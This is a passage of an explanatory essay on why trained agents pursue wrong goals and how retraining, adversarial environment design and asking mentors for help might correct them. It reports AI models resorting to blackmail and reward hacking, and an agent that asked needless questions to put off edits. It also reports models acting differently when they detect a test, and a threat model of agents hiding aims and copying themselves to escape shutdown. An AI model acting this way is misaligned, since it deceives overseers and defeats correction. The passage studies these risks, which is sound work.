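Some misbehaviour may come from the human writing that models are trained on. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company says newer models no longer do this. Models can also learn better dispositions from human writing. Some agents in the July incident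 refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical, and ExploitGym's scoring could not have trained them to do that.

Human writing may also explain why permission to cheat made such a difference in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In the texts a language model is trained on, people who cheat against the rules often do other dishonest things, while people who use a trick with permission usually don't. The model could therefore learn something different from the same rewarded action depending on how the prompt described it, whereas a Go network has no such associations.

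It is also harder to say which situations are new to a language model. The mouse had no experience of cheese in the middle of a maze, while a language model may have read a great deal about hacking before it first used a computer. It may also have read about its own tests, and it can reason about how a grader works, just as the models that tampered with the chess software reasoned about how to win. The guarantee for matching conditions covers only the average reward on the tasks an agent practised, so it does not cover dispositions that the agent picked up from text and that those tasks never brought out.

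The incidents of 2026 are therefore an imperfect test of the argument about game agents, because faulty rewards, unfamiliar situations and human text all contributed to them. An agent that learned almost entirely from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would be a better test if its designers could give it an exact reward and let it act in an open world.

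## Whether training can be kept matched to an open world

Designers can closely match training to use in chess with little effort, because the rules and the starting position never change. Doing so in an open world would take more work. They could keep training an agent on whatever it meets after release, so that training follows the world as it changes. They could also look in advance for situations in which a wrong goal would change the agent's behaviour, and train on those.

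### Retraining on whatever the agent meets

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that continued training can deal with distribution shift if no single decision matters much. When users of a translation program pick up new slang, for example, the program will mistranslate it until developers retrain the program on recent messages, but a few weeks of these mistakes do little harm. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

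The argument uses three quantities. The most that any one decision can cost is ρ, and T is the number of decisions. The delay before retraining is k, counted in decisions, so an agent making decision t + k has already trained on everything up to decision t. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an agent that always did what its designers wanted, to the order of

ρ · k · √T.

A bad decision can spoil many later ones, so it isn't obvious that the losses can be added up. Christiano solves this by defining Uₜ(y) as the expected value of the future if the agent outputs y at step t and does what its designers want from then on. Let yₜ be what the agent actually outputs and y*ₜ what its designers would want. Uₜ(yₜ) is calculated as if the agent behaves well from the next step on, so it equals Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁). The total loss is therefore the sum of the gaps Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ). Each gap is at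 most ρ and includes all the later harm caused by the decision at step t.

The square root comes from online learning, the theory of learners that improve while they work. Regret in this theory compares a learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) defines it as

Σ fₜ(xₜ) − min over x of Σ fₜ(x),

where fₜ(xₜ) is the loss in round t from the learner's choice xₜ. A learner can use online gradient descent, which moves its settings slightly downhill after each round. If the losses are convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, its regret is then at most of the order of √T. The total keeps growing, but the average per round shrinks towards zero.

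The table shows the low-stakes bound for ρ = 0.001, ignoring constants. The most that could be lost over T decisions is ρT.

| Delay k | Decisions T | Bound ρk√T | Total at stake ρT | Bound as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | Over 100%, so the bound is empty |

The share is k/√T, so ρ cancels out. But ρ still matters when the thing people care about has a fixed value. If a single decision could destroy all of that value, the bound would exceed it from the first decision onwards.

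For convex losses, the effect of the delay can be smaller than in the last row. A learner can treat each block of k decisions as one large decision with a loss of up to ρk. There are T/k blocks, so the bound becomes ρk√(T/k), or ρ√(kT), which is about 32% of the total in that row.

Some companies already retrain this way. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains its coding agent Composer on interactions with real users and produces a new version about every five hours. At that rate it would produce about 1,750 versions a year, so the improved bound would be around 2.4% of the total at stake if Composer's losses were convex. Cursor says it uses real interactions because a simulated user never quite matches a real one. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

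The agent also learned to issue broken commands to its tools, because this let it avoid negative rewards. Christiano's argument assumes that the reward measures what people want, and retraining cannot ensure that it does. Christiano also points out that even in a low-stakes world, things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes if people could not understand what each one did.

### The missing guarantee for neural networks

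Convexity means that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph. The slope gₜ at the learner's current settings xₜ then carries information about the best settings x*, however far away they are:

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x*) ≤ gₜ · (xₜ − x*).

If the loss is convex and the current settings do worse than x*, a small enough step downhill brings them closer to x*. The proof does not apply to a neural network, because its loss is not convex and can have many separate valleys, so a step downhill may lead away from x*.

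Christiano still expects something similar to hold. If training can't find the best possible network, that limits well-behaved and badly behaved agents alike, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. But this requires that the well-behaved network not be much harder to find than the badly behaved one. The mouse that learned "corner" shows why we can't assume this, though continued training on mazes with cheese elsewhere would at least penalise going to the corner.

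Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, show that part of the guarantee holds without convexity. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can make average regret vanish in general, but a randomised one can match the √T rate if it has access to a procedure that nearly minimises the sum of past losses. They consider this assumption reasonable because ordinary training seems to find good solutions in practice. However, their bound on average regret also grows with the number of adjustable values, d, roughly as d^1.5/√T. For a network with a million values, T would have to exceed 10¹⁸ before the bound fell below 1, even ignoring other constants. The bound therefore cannot explain why retraining a large network would work within any realistic number of decisions.

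Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters began to learn it more slowly right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million began to slow after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, first improved by more than 1.5% on their measure, then also began to decline.

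The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size. The decline also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes were not the only cause. The models were tiny by current standards and the changes were small, so the results suggest a risk for very long training but don't show that retraining fails today.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks kept their ability to learn for longer when tasks changed gradually. This supports the low-stakes argument more when the world changes gradually than when it changes suddenly. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) suggests that networks may lose this ability because training on early tasks moves their parameters into regions that gradient descent cannot leave.

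### Decisions that retraining cannot undo

Designers may be unable to correct an agent after the fact if it has already copied itself to another computer. Byrnes expects the usual way of debugging, watching an agent and changing its training, to break down for a related reason.

An agent that plans well prepares for likely obstacles, just as a person packs a lunch if they expect the cafeteria to be closed. If an agent expects its designers to switch it off or retrain it, and it wants something they don't, it might hide its aims, gather resources and copy itself to a place they can't reach. Byrnes accepts that the loop is a great approach for today's agents and will be for some time. Products and profits could therefore keep improving until agents became capable enough for the loop to fail, and that failure might be irreversible.

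This doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because he assumes that AI systems can neither corrupt their training quickly nor seize control of resources from people. If one output could start such a takeover, ρ would be enormous. Christiano splits alignment into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes, and started with the low-stakes decisions partly because they are easier to define. Byrnes objects that the low-stakes assumption will stop being true of capable agents. How soon depends partly on their surroundings, since the same agent can do far less in a sealed simulation than with access to a company's servers. An agent can also act before it is updated. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent went ahead after another had given it a six-minute deadline, and releasing a new version every five hours would not have stopped it.

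Even if the agent isn't scheming, low average regret is the wrong target when a mistake can be irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at step t is 0.01/√t, so it falls as the agent learns. Over a million steps, that chance averages only 0.00002 per step, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about two in a billion.

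AlphaZero never faced this problem, because no lost training game was final.

### Training for the worst distribution

If some mistakes are too costly to learn from after release, designers need the agent to meet the relevant situations beforehand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to do this with minimax expected regret. In the notation of levels θ, level distributions Λ and regret G, training looks for the policy π that achieves

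min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

An adversary chooses the level distribution on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result, and the policy is trained to minimize this shortfall, called regret. In a set of mazes where only 1% have their cheese outside the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.01. The adversary would pick only mazes from that 1%, and the mouse's regret would be 1.

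By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum is within ε of optimal for the intended goal under every distribution the adversary could have chosen, including the one the agent meets in use. The minimum is 0, because a policy that sees which level it is in can do the best thing in each. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε under the adversary's best choice, and its regret under any other choice can't be greater.

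With ε at 0.01, the policy can lose at most 0.01 on average in use. Under Theorem 1, an ordinarily trained policy could lose more than 0.891 in the same conditions. A mouse also gains nothing here by going to the corner in only half of the distinguishing mazes, because the adversary can choose that half. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of optimal under every distribution must be within ε of the minimax solution.

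The guarantee gets weaker when the adversary is imperfect or the agent can't see everything. If the adversary falls short of the worst distribution by at most η, the limit on regret becomes ε + η. If the agent can't tell which level it is in, even the best policy may have some regret. For example, if the levels include the two closed boxes, no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, so the minimax objective doesn't penalize a policy for regret of up to 0.5 in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective so that training keeps improving the policy in other levels after its worst-case regret can't be reduced further.

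An adversary that simply minimised the agent's return could wall off the cheese. No mouse could then reach it, so the agent would learn nothing from the maze. Regret in that maze is 0, so an adversary that maximises regret looks instead for mazes where a better mouse would have succeeded.

### How environment design works in practice

Nobody can search every distribution of levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested algorithms that approximate the adversary. They compared these algorithms with domain randomisation, which draws each new batch of training levels from a fixed distribution. The tasks were the one with cheese in the corner, one in which the cheese normally lies on a dish, and a maze version of Keys and Chests.

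One algorithm, robust prioritised level replay, samples new levels from the fixed distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. ACCEL extends this algorithm by also making small random changes to stored levels, so one useful maze can produce many similar ones.

Domain randomisation needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in Keys and Chests, as it did in the corner task. All the environment-design methods succeeded in the corner task with 1%, and some with less. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving every maze with a separate program. It was robust in all three tasks whenever there were any distinguishing levels, even one in 100,000.

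Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible result. In practice, it is estimated by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever had there. If a mouse has never found the cheese in some maze, both numbers are 0, so its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is 1. In a simple maze, the mouse may reach the cheese by luck, which reveals the error. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck in the levels that matter. There, ACCEL, the more flexible adversary, was more affected by errors in the estimate and did worse than domain randomisation.

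*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes flaws in existing estimates of regret and a new estimate that relies on the agent's value function. The new estimate may be less reliable when the value function has learned a proxy for the intended goal. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the end wall, so an estimate based on that critic could miss the regret of an agent that ran past the coin.

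### How the adversary resembles a self-play opponent

Minimax regret can be described as a game in which the agent picks a policy, an adversary picks a distribution of levels, and the adversary's payoff is the agent's regret. An equilibrium policy limits that regret whatever levels the adversary picks, much as an equilibrium strategy in chess would protect a player against every opponent.

A chess opponent also searches for positions the agent plays badly, so self-play already provides some of what an adversary would. But the opponent can only make legal moves and can't change what the agent has to achieve. In Go, no self-play opponent could correct an agent that had learned to aim for an 8-point lead instead of a win. An adversary that could set the number of points White gets for moving second would soon find games where getting that lead and winning require different moves.

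Self-play and an environment adversary can also both miss serious weaknesses in an agent. KataGo did not learn from self-play how dangerous the ring attack was, and after nine rounds of training against dedicated attackers it still lost to new versions of the attack. An environment adversary could miss the worst situations for similar reasons, especially if its estimates depend on what the agent has already tried. Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that does not miss them, just as the guarantee for self-play assumes that training has reached an equilibrium.

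### Situations that training cannot include

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels, for example in a simulator or in a world that another network generates, but not that designers know the proxy goal. In their main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and none of the methods could learn the intended goal when the fixed distribution contained no distinguishing levels. When edits could create such levels, ACCEL could learn the intended goal even if the fixed distribution contained none.

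Designers therefore don't have to guess that the mouse is heading for the corner, but someone has to make the position of the cheese adjustable, which is easy in a maze. In an open world, designers would have to decide whether to vary the weather, the user's health, the law, other agents' intentions and countless other things, and the adversary could test only what they had included.

An agent may also be able to tell a simulated situation from the real one. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2 at Cursor, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and then behaves differently than it does in production. Under Theorem 2, a recognisable simulation and its real counterpart are different levels. If training can include only the simulated one, the theorem places no limit on regret in the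 real one.

The reward also has to be correct on distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. An adversary that seeks high regret could then make matters worse. On an impossible programming task that rewards any agent whose code passes the tests, an honest agent earns 0 where a cheat could earn 1. The honest agent therefore has the highest possible regret under this reward, so the adversary would choose more tasks like it. Similarly, an adversary with Q\*bert's score as its reward would favour levels in which an agent could trigger the bug.

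It is risky to treat a level's reward as correct when it is uncertain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could regard the intended goal as underspecified in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty. For example, an agent could stop and ask for guidance.

### Agents that ask for help

In some situations, an agent can't learn safely without help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying can't know which is which until it is too late. A mentor can show the agent which action to take before it tries either.

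An agent with a mentor can provably do almost as well as the mentor in the long run while asking for help less and less often. This holds even when actions have irreversible effects, the number of possible situations is infinite and nobody resets the agent. A key assumption is that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. In the 2024 version, if the mentor's action is right for situation x′, using it in situation x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

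The 2024 paper also proves that, in the worst case, an agent must either ask its mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can avoid this dilemma if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The 2025 bound on average regret shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

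The practical difficulty is judging which situations are unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* describes tests of a CoinRun agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent could hand single moves to a second agent that had trained on such levels. Under five of the rules tested, it handed over a move when it was unsure which action to take. All five rules improved its results, but it mostly handed over moves at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin.

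The researchers then applied a program that detects unusual images to either the game's picture or the agent's internal representation of it. Using the internal representation worked better. But asking at random times did about as well as either version and clearly better than the rules based on uncertainty, probably because random requests also came early in a level.

To find out how much better asking could be, they trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which designers could not normally do. The controller that received the picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only what the agent's network had extracted from the picture, and it asked near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers suspect that the network did not represent the coin, because the coin was always at the end during training and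 the agent did not need to detect it. An agent can hardly detect that an object is in an unusual place if its network has discarded the information. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied did represent the cheese, so the same approach might work better there.

A later paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand over control to an expert, in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best possible policy. The agents had no contact with the expert in training, so the researchers chose among candidate policies using a simulation. The trained agent stood in for the expert, and a deliberately undertrained copy stood in for the agent that needed help.

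Language models can ask questions, but they often misjudge when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Leading models from early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks in up to three attempts when they had all the facts, but only 4–24% when they had to ask for what was missing. Some rarely asked and relied on confident guesses, while others asked broad questions that didn't address the missing facts.

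Newer studies find similar problems. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts. The agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similar facts that would not change it. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often made the opposite mistake as well, asking a question or proposing a change to the request when they already had enough information to act. These tests mostly concern missing details in a task, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal may have all the details and see nothing to ask about.

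Training can make an agent better at deciding when to ask questions, provided the reward is well designed. Trinh and colleagues scored a model on both the share of gaps it resolved and the share of its questions that were relevant, so asking about everything scored low. Finding 80% of the gaps with 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on a reward of this kind asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. Cursor's agent, trained on interactions with real users, learned to ask unnecessary questions to put off edits that might get a bad score.
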